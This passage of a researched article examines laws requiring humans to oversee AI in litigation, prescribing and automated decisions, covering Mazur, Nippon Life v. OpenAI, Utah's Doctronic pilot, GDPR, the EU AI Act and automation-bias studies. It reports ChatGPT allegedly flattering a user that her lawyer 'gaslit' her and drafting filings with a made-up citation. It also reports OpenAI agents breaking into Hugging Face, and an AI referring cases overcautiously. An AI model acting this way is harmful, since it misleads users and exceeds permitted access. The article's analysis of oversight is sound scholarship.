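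*Mazur* was about human staff, so the view that a solicitor may also supervise software by sampling its work is an inference from the case. Before the appeal, the Law Society said in its guidance that it was unresolved whether letting AI make key litigation decisions was legitimate, according to Legal Futures' *Law Society calls for urgent SRA advice on impact of Mazur*. Datoo, who co-chairs the Law Society's Technology and Law Committee, thinks *Mazur* could not have settled the question, because the Act does not specify when a system stops being a lawyer's tool and starts to run part of the case.

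The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) revised its supervision guidance in June 2026. Legal Futures' *SRA rewrites supervision guidance after Mazur ruling* reports that firms may use AI to support supervision, but an authorised individual must remain accountable for the process and the work. The law firm RPC, in *Lawyers Covered* (2026), adds that supervision arrangements that exist only on paper will not satisfy the regulator. However, accountability alone does not determine how many documents someone has to read.

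Sampling is good at catching mistakes that software makes consistently, but it often misses the occasional fabrications that have embarrassed many lawyers. Suppose software produces 1,000 claims and a solicitor reads 50 of them at random. If the software has misunderstood a rule and gets 200 claims wrong, the solicitor will almost certainly notice. If it has made up a fact in ten claims, the chance that the sample contains even one of them is about 40 percent.

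Datoo compares the lawyer in such an arrangement to a fuse, which burns out when something goes wrong but does not direct the current. If the software picks the next step, drafts the claim and files it, and the lawyer reviews it only nominally, the lawyer may be taking the blame for a process that somebody else controls. Lady Justice Andrews, who agreed with Birss, would ask whether the unauthorised person is really acting on behalf of the authorised one. With software, it might make more sense to ask whether the lawyer is acting on behalf of the company that built the system.

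### Garfield Law

Garfield Law, an English firm that the SRA authorised in 2025, combines software with a required lawyer. Its AI system helps businesses recover debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court. Under conditions reported in Solicitor News' *SRA approves first AI-driven law firm*, the system needs the client's approval for each step and may not propose case law, because the SRA saw a high risk that it would invent cases.

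In Legal Futures' *Pioneering AI law firm untroubled by impact of Mazur*, published before the appeal, the firm's founder, Philip Young, said the High Court's ruling did not threaten it. He argued that the software cannot conduct litigation because it is not a "person" under the Act. He also said that a qualified solicitor, then Young himself, checked every document before it went out.

The argument about personhood would not help a software company that had no solicitor, because the company is a legal person and could itself be conducting the litigation. Checking every document is the stronger protection, and it goes beyond what *Mazur* now seems to require for routine work by human staff. Young said he would hire more solicitors if there were too many documents for him to check. A competitor that checked only a sample would not have to, so Young's extra staffing costs would rise as his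 business grew.

Much of the firm's work needs no authorised lawyer. Young said that 70 to 80 percent of letters demanding payment lead to payment or another resolution before anyone goes to court, and work before a court case is unlikely to count as the conduct of litigation.

The television programme *Dispatches* compared Garfield with a trainee solicitor on a builder's claim for £4,500. The trainee took four hours and cost £1,080 including tax, while Garfield took less than ten minutes and cost £120. The trainee's supervisor, who didn't know which documents were whose, preferred the trainee's because they contained more information. The builder said he would choose the AI. One claim is weak evidence of quality, but it shows why a client with £4,500 at stake might accept a less detailed document for a ninth of the price.

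In February 2026, the SRA authorised a second AI firm, LawFairy, which works on immigration. Thomas (2026) writes in *Future of law* that no other country's regulator is taking the same approach.

### Going to court without a lawyer

Individuals can represent themselves instead of hiring a lawyer, and AI can now write their documents. Kalish cites two studies that found writing flagged as AI-generated in more than 18 percent of filings by self-represented litigants in the United States, a share that has risen every year since ChatGPT's release. The figure is a rough guide to how many people use AI, because detection software can mistake stilted human prose for a machine's and can miss AI text that the litigant has rewritten. It also doesn't show whether these people would otherwise have hired a lawyer, written something worse or given up.

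A human still has to sign the papers and answer the judge, but people can do this in their own cases without a lawyer. They have no law license to lose and often can't easily tell whether an AI's draft is sound. Companies can't represent themselves in federal court, so AI reduces an individual's dependence on lawyers more than a company's.

English litigants can represent themselves too, but Birss confirmed that they cannot hand the conduct of their case to an unauthorised third party. A postal worker may deliver the claim form, because that is a mechanical task. In an earlier case, the Court of Appeal decided that an unauthorised company was conducting litigation when it took responsibility for formally serving one. By the same reasoning, a litigant could probably use a chatbot's draft, but a company that took over filing and serving documents for litigants would risk breaking the rule.

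*Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, in a federal court in Illinois, is among the first cases to test whether an AI company is practising law when its software does this work. The facts below are the plaintiff's allegations, as Kalish reports them. In January 2024, Graciela Dela Torre settled a claim for long-term disability benefits with her employer's insurer. A year later she asked her lawyer about reopening it, and he told her she had signed away that right. She uploaded their correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether he had "gaslit" her, and it answered that he had. She dismissed her lawyers and filed two lawsuits, with more than 60 filings and a subpoena. ChatGPT wrote all of these documents, which included a made-up citation.

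Nippon Life accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement, aiding an abuse of the legal process, and practising law without a licence. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT is a helpful tool that widens access to justice. It also argues that a system that predicts words from patterns in its training data cannot have the knowledge and intent that the interference and aiding claims require.

Nippon Life answers that a company is responsible for its tools, and that OpenAI showed the necessary intent in how it trained the model. It also alleges that OpenAI knew about the conversations because it monitors chats. In a later motion, Nippon Life pointed to OpenAI's report on how OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The report described the agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal and as acting on what they knew. OpenAI argues that persistence is not enough and that the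 system must have desired the result.

Kalish thinks OpenAI is inconsistent in praising ChatGPT's legal work while denying that it can give legal advice. The two positions are easier to reconcile than he suggests, since a printed form can also be useful in court even though it has no knowledge of the law. But ChatGPT allegedly told a client that her lawyer had misled her, which a printed form can't do. Kalish writes that if a friend without a licence had done what ChatGPT allegedly did, the case would be easy to decide.

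Illinois's law of 1917 forbids companies to provide legal services, which seems to be what Nippon Life alleges, but Nippon Life brought its claim of unauthorised practice under an older statute aimed at unlicensed individuals. A ruling might therefore depend on the choice of statute and leave the larger question open. The case was still pending on 9 October 2026.

If the allegations are true, Dela Torre's lawyer refused to take a hopeless step, as a required human is supposed to be able to do. His refusal could not stop her, because she was always free to represent herself. Before AI, though, she would have had to write 60 filings herself, and the effort would have discouraged most people. That effort also discouraged people with good claims. A decision against OpenAI could harm them, because an AI company that faced liability for bad legal advice might stop its software from giving any.

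### Whom the licence protects

Bibas argues that licensing hurts the clients it is supposed to protect. Lawyers work on contingency, for a share of the winnings, in disputes worth about $50,000 or more. Many people with a divorce, an eviction or a dispute over a job contract can't pay $200 an hour. He cites surveys in which nearly 30 percent of Americans' legal needs go unmet. Free work by lawyers has never come close to meeting those needs, and he points out that supplying enough of it would ruin the lawyers who make their living from such cases.

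He also doubts that licensing guarantees quality. Lawyers must complete three years of law school and pass an exam, but the authorities rarely suspend or disbar incompetent ones. He would license other people to do simpler work, as medicine does with nurse practitioners and midwives, and let AI help with litigation, contracts and employment advice. He argues that AI help for people without lawyers should be compared with no help at all, and he thinks AI is probably already better at the work than most people who represent themselves. Judges could still sanction anyone who files claims without checking them.

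Pasquale (2019), in *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines*, defends the human role on different grounds. He argues that a legal decision is legitimate only if a responsible person gives reasons for it in language that the people affected can understand. He imagines a traffic camera that issues fines and takes the money straight from the driver's bank account, with no appeal. No official's bias affects the result, but the driver has nobody to argue with, and responsibility has moved to programmers who don't have to explain themselves. He therefore prefers software that assists lawyers to software that replaces them, though he accepts a chatbot issuing fishing licences.

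Part of this argument is dated because Pasquale was writing about programs that turn law into fixed rules, such as tax software. He objected that computer code removes the flexibility of legal language, but current AI systems write in ordinary language and will produce reasons for whatever they propose. His question about who answers for those reasons still applies. He warned that the makers of legal software can mislead their users and then use their terms of service to deny them compensation, whereas the plaintiff in *Nippon Life* is the user's opponent.

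Bibas and Pasquale disagree less than their titles suggest. Bibas would keep human lawyers in serious criminal cases, and perhaps in divorce and child custody, because frightened or grieving clients need a counsellor as well as drafted documents. They disagree about people with small claims and no money. Pasquale observes that the worse the current human service is, the better software looks. This is a fair warning against letting a neglected service set the standard, but it does little to help a tenant who faces eviction next week.

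The present licensing rules are also stricter than Pasquale's principle requires. Under that principle, the responsible person could be a paralegal or a trained adviser. A signature alone would not meet his standard, because a self-represented litigant is formally responsible for an AI-written brief but may be unable to explain it when the judge asks.

Bibas reads the evidence as showing that lawyers make a difference where procedure is formal and adversarial, but perhaps not much where it is simple. He would simplify procedure in small cases and let judges or clerks ask the basic questions themselves. In one California county, one small claims courtroom handled around 5,000 cases a year, with an average of 57 days from complaint to trial. Some small claims courts ban lawyers altogether. If more disputes moved to courts like these, many people would no longer need a lawyer or a chatbot that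 imitates one, though they would still need a judge with time to hear them.

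## Doctors who must authorise prescriptions

State and federal laws in the United States reserve prescribing for licensed clinicians, usually doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Patients can't write their own prescriptions, although they can represent themselves in court. The rule covers renewals too, so someone who has taken the same blood pressure pill for ten years still needs a clinician's authorisation when the prescription runs out.

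In January 2026, Utah became the first state to let an AI system renew some prescriptions. Doctronic, which built the system, had argued in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without talking to the patient, or after asking a standard set of questions. It added that all but five of Utah's counties are at least partly short of primary care doctors, and that patients whose renewals are delayed may stop taking their medicine.

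### What Utah waived

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and gave it the power to waive a state rule for one named company for a limited time. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the head of the agency that regulates the activity must also sign the waiver. For prescriptions, that agency is the state's Division of Professional Licensing.

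The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out Doctronic's waiver. Despite the title, both agencies and the company signed it in October 2025. For twelve months, the software may authorise renewals for Utah residents, and the Division will not treat this as unlawful practice. The Division also agreed not to enforce some of its rules on unprofessional conduct against doctors who rely on the software and whose only role is to be the named prescriber.

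The office tells patients in its FAQ that the licensing standards for responsible clinicians are "untouched". Patients can still sue, but the regulator is unlikely to act against a doctor who only lends their name to a renewal, even if the written standards are unchanged.

The original list had 192 drugs, from vitamin D to blood thinners, for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The office later removed flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills. That would leave 190. The software may not start a treatment, change a dose or renew prescriptions for controlled substances (drugs under extra legal restrictions because people may abuse them). ICT&health's *AI schrijft zelfstandig herhaalmedicatie voor* lists opioids, stimulants for ADHD and injectable drugs among the other exclusions.

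Patients first prove their identity and photograph the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks the prescription against a national database, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. If it finds no problem, it recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists can send a renewal back to a doctor.

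Doctronic charges $4 for a renewal. At an assumed rate of $150 an hour, $4 pays for 96 seconds of a doctor's time, with nothing left for the software or the identity check. Doctronic therefore has a strong reason to want doctors to spend less time reviewing each renewal.

The signed agreement makes Doctronic responsible for running the system but does not require malpractice insurance. The office now states in its FAQ that companies in the programme must either carry malpractice insurance that covers harm from AI or insure themselves. A self-insured company might not have the money to pay an injured patient.

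### From every renewal to a sample

Under the original agreement, doctors would review less as the trial went on. In phase one, a doctor licensed in Utah would review each renewal for the first 250 patients before it went to the pharmacy. In phase two, the software would send renewals for the next 1,000 patients straight to the pharmacy, and doctors would review all of them afterwards. After that, doctors would review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month.

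Utah's waiver permits the software to authorise renewals, but during phase one the safety protocol in the same agreement requires a doctor to approve each one first. Many reports, however, described the last stage as though it had already begun. Constantin (2026), in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*, wrote that Utah had let a chatbot renew prescriptions "without a doctor". The Utah Department of Commerce had encouraged this reading by calling the system autonomous in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*.

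The trial seems to have spent its whole first year in phase one. In April, the state told its medical licensing board that a doctor reviewed every renewal before it went to a pharmacy. A status update in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, still current in June, listed the trial as in phase one. In July, ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. But in October, Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported that doctors still had to approve every recommendation. The office's FAQ in late November set conditions for phase two but did not report that Doctronic had met them. It still gave October 2026 as the end of the trial's term and said the office would decide on any extension.

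The office had also made phase two harder to reach. Doctronic now needs the office's approval and 250 prescriptions in each group of medications before that group can advance, rather than 250 cases in total. If the groups are the nine classes in the original drug list, completing phase one for all of them would take at least 2,250 prescriptions. Common blood pressure pills could then reach phase two long before rarely requested eye drops.

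### The first five months

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the results that the state released after five months. The percentages convert to the following numbers for every 100 requests:

| What the AI did | What the doctor concluded | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | Renewal was appropriate | 66 |
| Recommended renewal | More information was needed, such as a lab result | 6 |
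| Passed the case to a doctor | The caution was appropriate | 19 |
| Passed the case to a doctor | The AI was too cautious | 9 |

Doctors therefore agreed with the AI in about 85 cases out of 100. At the launch, Deseret News (2026) had reported Doctronic's claim that its system matched doctors' treatment plans 99 percent of the time. That figure came from a study of 500 urgent-care consultations that Doctronic's two founders co-wrote. It provides little evidence about renewals, which involve deciding whether a patient should stay on a drug.

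In *Healthcare AI*, its slides for the licensing board, the State of Utah said that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. If so, some of the disagreements with the AI may reflect differences between doctors more than mistakes by the AI. But two doctors can also agree because both missed the same thing.

Agreement rates don't measure harm to patients. The doctors judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered, so they might not have noticed a question it failed to ask. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether to require access to the patient's health record, and the state later listed better use of records among its improvements to the trial. To measure harm, someone would have to follow the patients after they took the drugs and compare them with similar patients whose own doctors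 had renewed their prescriptions.

By the time of its status update, the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents. It had two monthly reports from Doctronic, which rated the risk in cases of disagreement as none, minor or minor to moderate. This suggests that serious problems are not common, but it doesn't rule out rare ones. Even if the state had followed 250 patients closely and found no serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could be as high as about 1.2 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

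The data also don't show how carefully the doctors reviewed each case. They wanted more information in 6 cases and thought the AI too cautious in 9. In the other 85, they may have checked every answer before agreeing, or they may have agreed because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. The state could learn more by recording how long each review took and by including a few renewals with known errors to see whether doctors caught them.

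The 6 disputed renewals would matter more in phase three. If the same rates held for 1,000 requests, the AI would recommend about 720 renewals, including 65 for which a doctor would have wanted more information. A sample of 5 to 10 percent would include between three and six of those, and the patients would already have their drugs. The regulator would learn from the sample that a problem existed if doctors who now rarely handled routine renewals had kept the skill to recognise it.

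In phase three, about a third of requests would still reach a doctor. Doctors would handle the 280 cases the AI referred to them and review between 36 and 72 of its renewals. Eliminating the 87 overcautious referrals would save more reviews than ending the sampling. According to the office's FAQ, its agreements leave companies nothing to gain by referring fewer cases to doctors. This is hard to believe if the company pays for the doctor's time.

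### The board that could not stop the trial

The medical licensing board, whose members are doctors and physician assistants, learned of the agreement only after the system was in use. In a letter dated 20 April and signed by eleven of its fourteen members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the trial immediately. The members argued that each refill is a clinical decision, because a doctor has to check for side effects, new drug interactions and whether the medicine still works. They warned that patients who keep refilling without this assessment could stay on outdated treatment for years.

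The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the heads of the two agencies replied that a doctor reviewed every renewal, so the trial already met the standard of care. They also pointed out that the board's role was only advisory and that several medical professionals had reviewed the proposal before launch.

This was a good answer to anyone who thought the AI was already prescribing alone, but it answered the board less well, because phase one was meant to decide whether doctors could stop reviewing renewals in advance. The state also didn't say what the medical reviewers had concluded overall. And doctors' approval of each renewal doesn't prove that the care is good, since doctors can miss things too.

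KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* reports that board members asked whether a doctor could opt out. Zach Boyd, who runs the AI office, replied that the choice belonged to the patient because Doctronic sold directly to consumers. So the doctor who wrote the original prescription can't keep it out of the trial either. The doctors who review renewals for Doctronic can reject them, but only while the agreement requires their advance approval.

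The federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software, so it might have been able to intervene. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the agency has signalled it doesn't plan to. Doctronic treats its system as part of medical practice, which states regulate, and its executives wouldn't tell a reporter whether they had sought the FDA's permission. Daniel Aaron, a doctor and law professor at the University of Utah, complained to KUER that patients had neither the usual federal protections nor the usual state ones. He wanted the state to suspend the trial and redesign it.

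Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, argued in a commentary that the contract left it unclear how far Doctronic would be liable for injuries its errors caused. Injured patients can still sue, but that doesn't settle how a court would divide the blame between the company and the doctor named on the renewal. The state later listed clearer liability terms among its changes. Mello also warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor makes major changes to a system after a customer has accepted it, and those changes get less scrutiny than the original did. The state has since listed her among its outside advisers.

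Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks Utah has in effect given a medical licence to something that isn't human. He doesn't oppose AI prescribing, but wants systems to meet common standards first, as doctors must complete years of training and pass tests. A trial like Utah's might supply some of the evidence for such a licence, but it would be a poor substitute for one, because the deal with Doctronic listed the system's agreement with doctors as a measure but set no pass mark.

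The board's protest did not stop the trial, but it had some effect. The board now has a working group that meets regularly with the AI office to discuss proposals. The board's doctors had no legal power to refuse the waiver, but the state seems to have been uncomfortable running medical trials that they publicly opposed.

### From renewals to new prescriptions

On 5 October 2026, Utah announced three more trials. August AI will renew existing prescriptions, as Doctronic does, and Expect Fitness will draft physical therapy plans for women with pelvic floor problems. Nolla Health's system goes further by prescribing acne creams and gels to patients who have not had them before. It scores photographs of the patient's face, collects their medical history, and chooses from eight drugs.

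HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that doctors must approve the prescriptions Nolla's AI writes for its first 100 patients before the patients receive them. For the next 400 patients, doctors will review the prescriptions weekly after the AI has sent them, and after that they will check at least 10 percent each month. A doctor chosen by the licensing board will oversee the reviews. Nolla was the first company to meet the board before being approved.

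Nolla's agreement also sets the kind of pass mark that Doctronic's lacked. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), two doctors will review each prescription in the first phase. To advance, the AI must agree with them at least 95 percent of the time and never miss a case in which the rules forbid the drug. Doctors accepted 91 percent of the renewals that Doctronic's system recommended. The two figures measure different tasks, but 91 percent would fall short if the state applied Nolla's standard to renewals.

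### Congress and Illinois

A Utah waiver can't change federal law. The Healthy Technology Act, which Representative David Schweikert of Arizona introduced in January 2025, would let an AI system qualify as a prescriber under the federal drug law if a state authorised it and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised it. The House sent the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee. It has not become law, and it will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027. In November 2026, Holland & Knight still counted the federal prescription requirement among the limits states can't change.

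The bill would make clear that federal law allows software to prescribe, but companies would need the FDA's authorisation, which Utah did not require of Doctronic. States could still refuse to allow it. Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI, and lawmakers in Iowa and Idaho have proposed licensing AI medical services.

Illinois, by contrast, has restricted AI's role. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, forbids anyone to offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts the therapy. Therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but they need the client's written consent if it records or transcribes a session. They may not let it make therapeutic decisions or hold therapeutic conversations with clients, and they must review and approve any treatment plan it drafts. The state can impose fines of up to $10,000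 per violation.

Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots mainly requires them to disclose that they are AI and limits what they may do with personal information. The AI office argues that these standards gave companies a defined way to offer such chatbots in the state.

Illinois requires a human to conduct therapy conversations and approve treatment plans. AI can shorten a therapist's paperwork, but a therapist who takes on twice as many clients still has to talk to all of them. Utah's trials require much less of a doctor's time, and the state can reduce that time further without changing the law.

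The Illinois law covers services offered as therapy, so it does little about general-purpose chatbots that don't claim to provide it. Someone who can't afford a therapist can still describe their depression to one of these chatbots, and no licensed professional has to review the answer.

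## People who must review automated decisions

Banks, insurers and employers increasingly use software to assess loan applications, medical claims and staff. Some laws require a human to take part in these decisions, mainly to protect the people affected. The reviewer may be a doctor, but also a bank clerk or manager who needs no licence.

A reviewer can correct the software only if they are present, understand the case, have time to examine it and have the power to overrule the result. All the laws below require a human at some point, and several require competence or the power to overrule, but none sets a minimum time for the review.

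### Decisions based "solely" on software

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A company may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes this necessary, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Where the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. In those cases, there may be no human involved until after the decision, and then only if the person asks.

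A company might try to avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. European data protection authorities warned against this in their 2018 guidelines, which require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. The UK has since added a similar test to its own version of the GDPR, which treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement".

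The EU's Court of Justice considered a less obvious way to avoid the rule in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her, the company gave her her score and outlined how it calculated scores, but kept the weight of each factor secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

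According to the German court that referred the case, banks turned down almost every applicant whose score was too low. The Court of Justice concluded that the score played a "determining role" in granting credit, so calculating it was itself an automated decision. Otherwise neither company would have had to explain the result to OQ. SCHUFA could have said that it decided nothing, and the bank generally would not have known how SCHUFA calculated the score. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which a company can break even if no customer invokes it.

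After this ruling, Article 22 still covers a score that the bank nearly always follows, even if a clerk makes the final decision. How often people follow the software has become legal evidence, but it is imperfect because careful clerks would also agree with an accurate score most of the time. To show that its clerks exercised judgement, a bank would need examples of them departing from the score, with their reasons.

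The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the change would move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early compromise text from the member states, which appeared to drop the change. The member states agreed their negotiating position on the wider reform on 21 October 2026. Talks with the European Parliament will start once Parliament has agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

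### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The current text of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires companies that make high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The companies must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias.

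The organisation that uses the system also has duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. It must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. Support could include enough time for each case, but the AI Act doesn't say so. An employer could appoint a well-trained manager with full authority to overrule the software but assign her 400 cases a day, leaving her little time to review each one.

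The Act is strictest about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. However, EU or national law can lift this requirement as disproportionate in policing, border control, migration and asylum, where a false match could get someone arrested or deported.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July moved the date for systems used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Until December 2027, someone a bank rejects because of a score will have to rely on Article 22.

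Regulators will also have to decide how to test whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes options ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments. Regulators can use a checklist to confirm that a reviewer has attended a course and has a stop button, but they need an experiment to find out whether the reviewer would notice a bad decision.

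### Insurance denials and dismissals in the United States

US states have passed narrower laws about particular decisions. Rinehart counts seven recent ones on insurance. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, lets only a doctor or another licensed health professional deny care as medically unnecessary, and that person must be competent in the clinical issues. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 requires an insurer's medical director to review each such denial individually. The director must exercise independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source.

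California's legislature passed the No Robo Bosses Act (SB 947) on 31 August 2026. The bill would forbid employers to rely solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers, according to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026). If a system was the main basis for the decision, a human would have to "review and corroborate" it, according to *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours* (2026), an article republished by the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. Workers could also request the data behind the decision. Governor Gavin Newsom had until 30 September to sign or veto the bill, according to California Employment Law Report's *2027's Potential New Employment Laws Are Sitting on Governor Newsom's Desk* (2026). If he signed it, it would take effect on 1 January 2027 unless it set its own date.

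Newsom had vetoed the same senator's broader bill, which also covered hiring and promotion, in October 2025. According to HR Dive, he complained that it would burden businesses that used "even the most innocuous tools" while failing to deal directly with misuse. SB 947 covers only discipline and dismissal, so it wouldn't help a job applicant rejected by software.

| Rule | Who must take part | What the person must do or be able to do |
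|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A human, unless an exception applies | Have real influence on the decision, and authority and competence to change it (guidelines) |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | A trained and competent overseer | Understand, override and stop the system |
| California, insurance | A licensed and clinically competent professional | Make the decision to deny |
| Arizona, insurance | The insurer's medical director | Review each denial and use independent judgement |
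| California, dismissal (SB 947, if signed) | A human reviewer, if software was the main basis | Review and corroborate the decision |

Under SB 947, a worker's right to a review would depend on how much the employer relied on the software. A manager could claim that a productivity score was only one of several factors, and the employer would then not owe a review. In the SCHUFA ruling, the court dealt with a similar claim by looking at what banks did with the scores. California's courts could do the same, but a worker challenging a dismissal would probably need figures on many other dismissals.

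### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Long before these laws, insurers in many states needed a doctor's decision to refuse a claim on medical grounds. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023), a report by the news organisations The Capitol Forum and ProPublica, described how the insurer handled some of these refusals. A system called PxDx checked the diagnosis on each claim against a list of those for which Cigna considered the test or procedure appropriate. If the diagnosis wasn't on the list, the claim went to one of the company's doctors, who could reject claims in batches without opening any patient's file.

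According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that rate, 300,000 claims would take 100 hours, whereas spending five minutes on each would take 25,000 hours. If a doctor's time costs $150 an hour, a five-minute review costs $12.50 and a 1.2-second one costs 5 cents.

Cigna replied that the reporting had mischaracterised PxDx. The company described the system as simple sorting technology, without AI, that helped it pay doctors faster for common, inexpensive tests. It also said that the review happened after treatment, so nobody went without care because of it. But a patient whose claim Cigna rejected could still face a bill. One patient in the article, himself a doctor, was billed $350 for a vitamin D test.

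The first part of the reply may be right without answering the complaint. If a rule on the list is sound, a doctor doesn't need long to see that a test fails it. But the list can't account for unusual patients, whose files a doctor would have to open. Patients can appeal, but the reporters found that Cigna expected only about 5 percent to do so.

In July 2023, patients sued Cigna in federal court in California (*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*). They argue that their insurance plans promised a decision by a medical director, and that signing off on a batch of claims does not count as one. In March 2025 the judge dismissed part of the case and let the rest continue. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish how the doctors had worked.

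If the reporting is accurate, the doctors had the competence and formal power to pay the claims, but not the time. A law like Arizona's would make batch rejections hard to defend, but it would be much less effective against a doctor who opened each file for ten seconds.

### How well people check machines

Professionals often follow a machine's mistakes even when they have time to think. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate breast scans on a standard scale. Each scan came with a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had in fact chosen the ratings, and after ten practice scans with correct ratings they made 12 of the next 40 wrong. The radiologists gave the correct rating this often:

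| Radiologist's experience | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Extensive | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group did far worse when the suggestion was wrong. The setting was artificial, because few hospitals would buy a system that was wrong 30 percent of the time, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. But a system that makes fewer mistakes might give radiologists even less reason to doubt its suggestions.

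Training people to be wary of AI may not be enough to keep them from accepting its errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to check its output. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. The researchers put errors into the advice on three of the cases for half of the doctors. Those doctors averaged 73 percent, while the others averaged 85 percent. The doctors could ignore the advice and knew that it could be wrong. This is a problem for Article 14, which relies partly on overseers' awareness of automation bias.

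People may also lose the skill they need to check the machine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) reports on 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI to help find precancerous growths in the bowel. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one such growth in 28.4 percent of patients in the three months before AI arrived, and in 22.4 percent of the patients they examined without AI in the three months after.

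This fits a loss of skill, but the study did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so something else may have changed. The centres carried out far more colonoscopies in the later period, and busier doctors may have been less thorough. Perhaps the later patients also had fewer growths, since even the examinations that used AI found them in only 25.3 percent of patients, fewer than before its introduction. Three months also seems a short time for a doctor who has done 2,000 examinations to lose much skill.

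The Polish system and the imaginary one in the mammography study each advised on a single image or examination. AI agents, which carry out many steps by themselves, are harder to review. The best recent evidence comes from programmers. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic (2026) analysed how people used its coding agent. New users let the agent run without approving each action in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40 percent. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns compared with 5 percent for new users.

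Many of these users seem to have switched from approving every step to watching for trouble, which may be a better use of their time. But the data don't show how many harmful actions they missed, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the findings because it sells the agent. Programmers can also often test the result and undo a mistake, unlike a reviewer who has just confirmed somebody's dismissal.

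Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that reviewing agents makes people worse at reviewing them, or, in their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, actions and explanations faster than anyone can read them, and keeps asking for permission. The user gets used to agreeing, which the paper calls approval fatigue. As the agent does more of the work, the user practises less and understands less of what it is doing.

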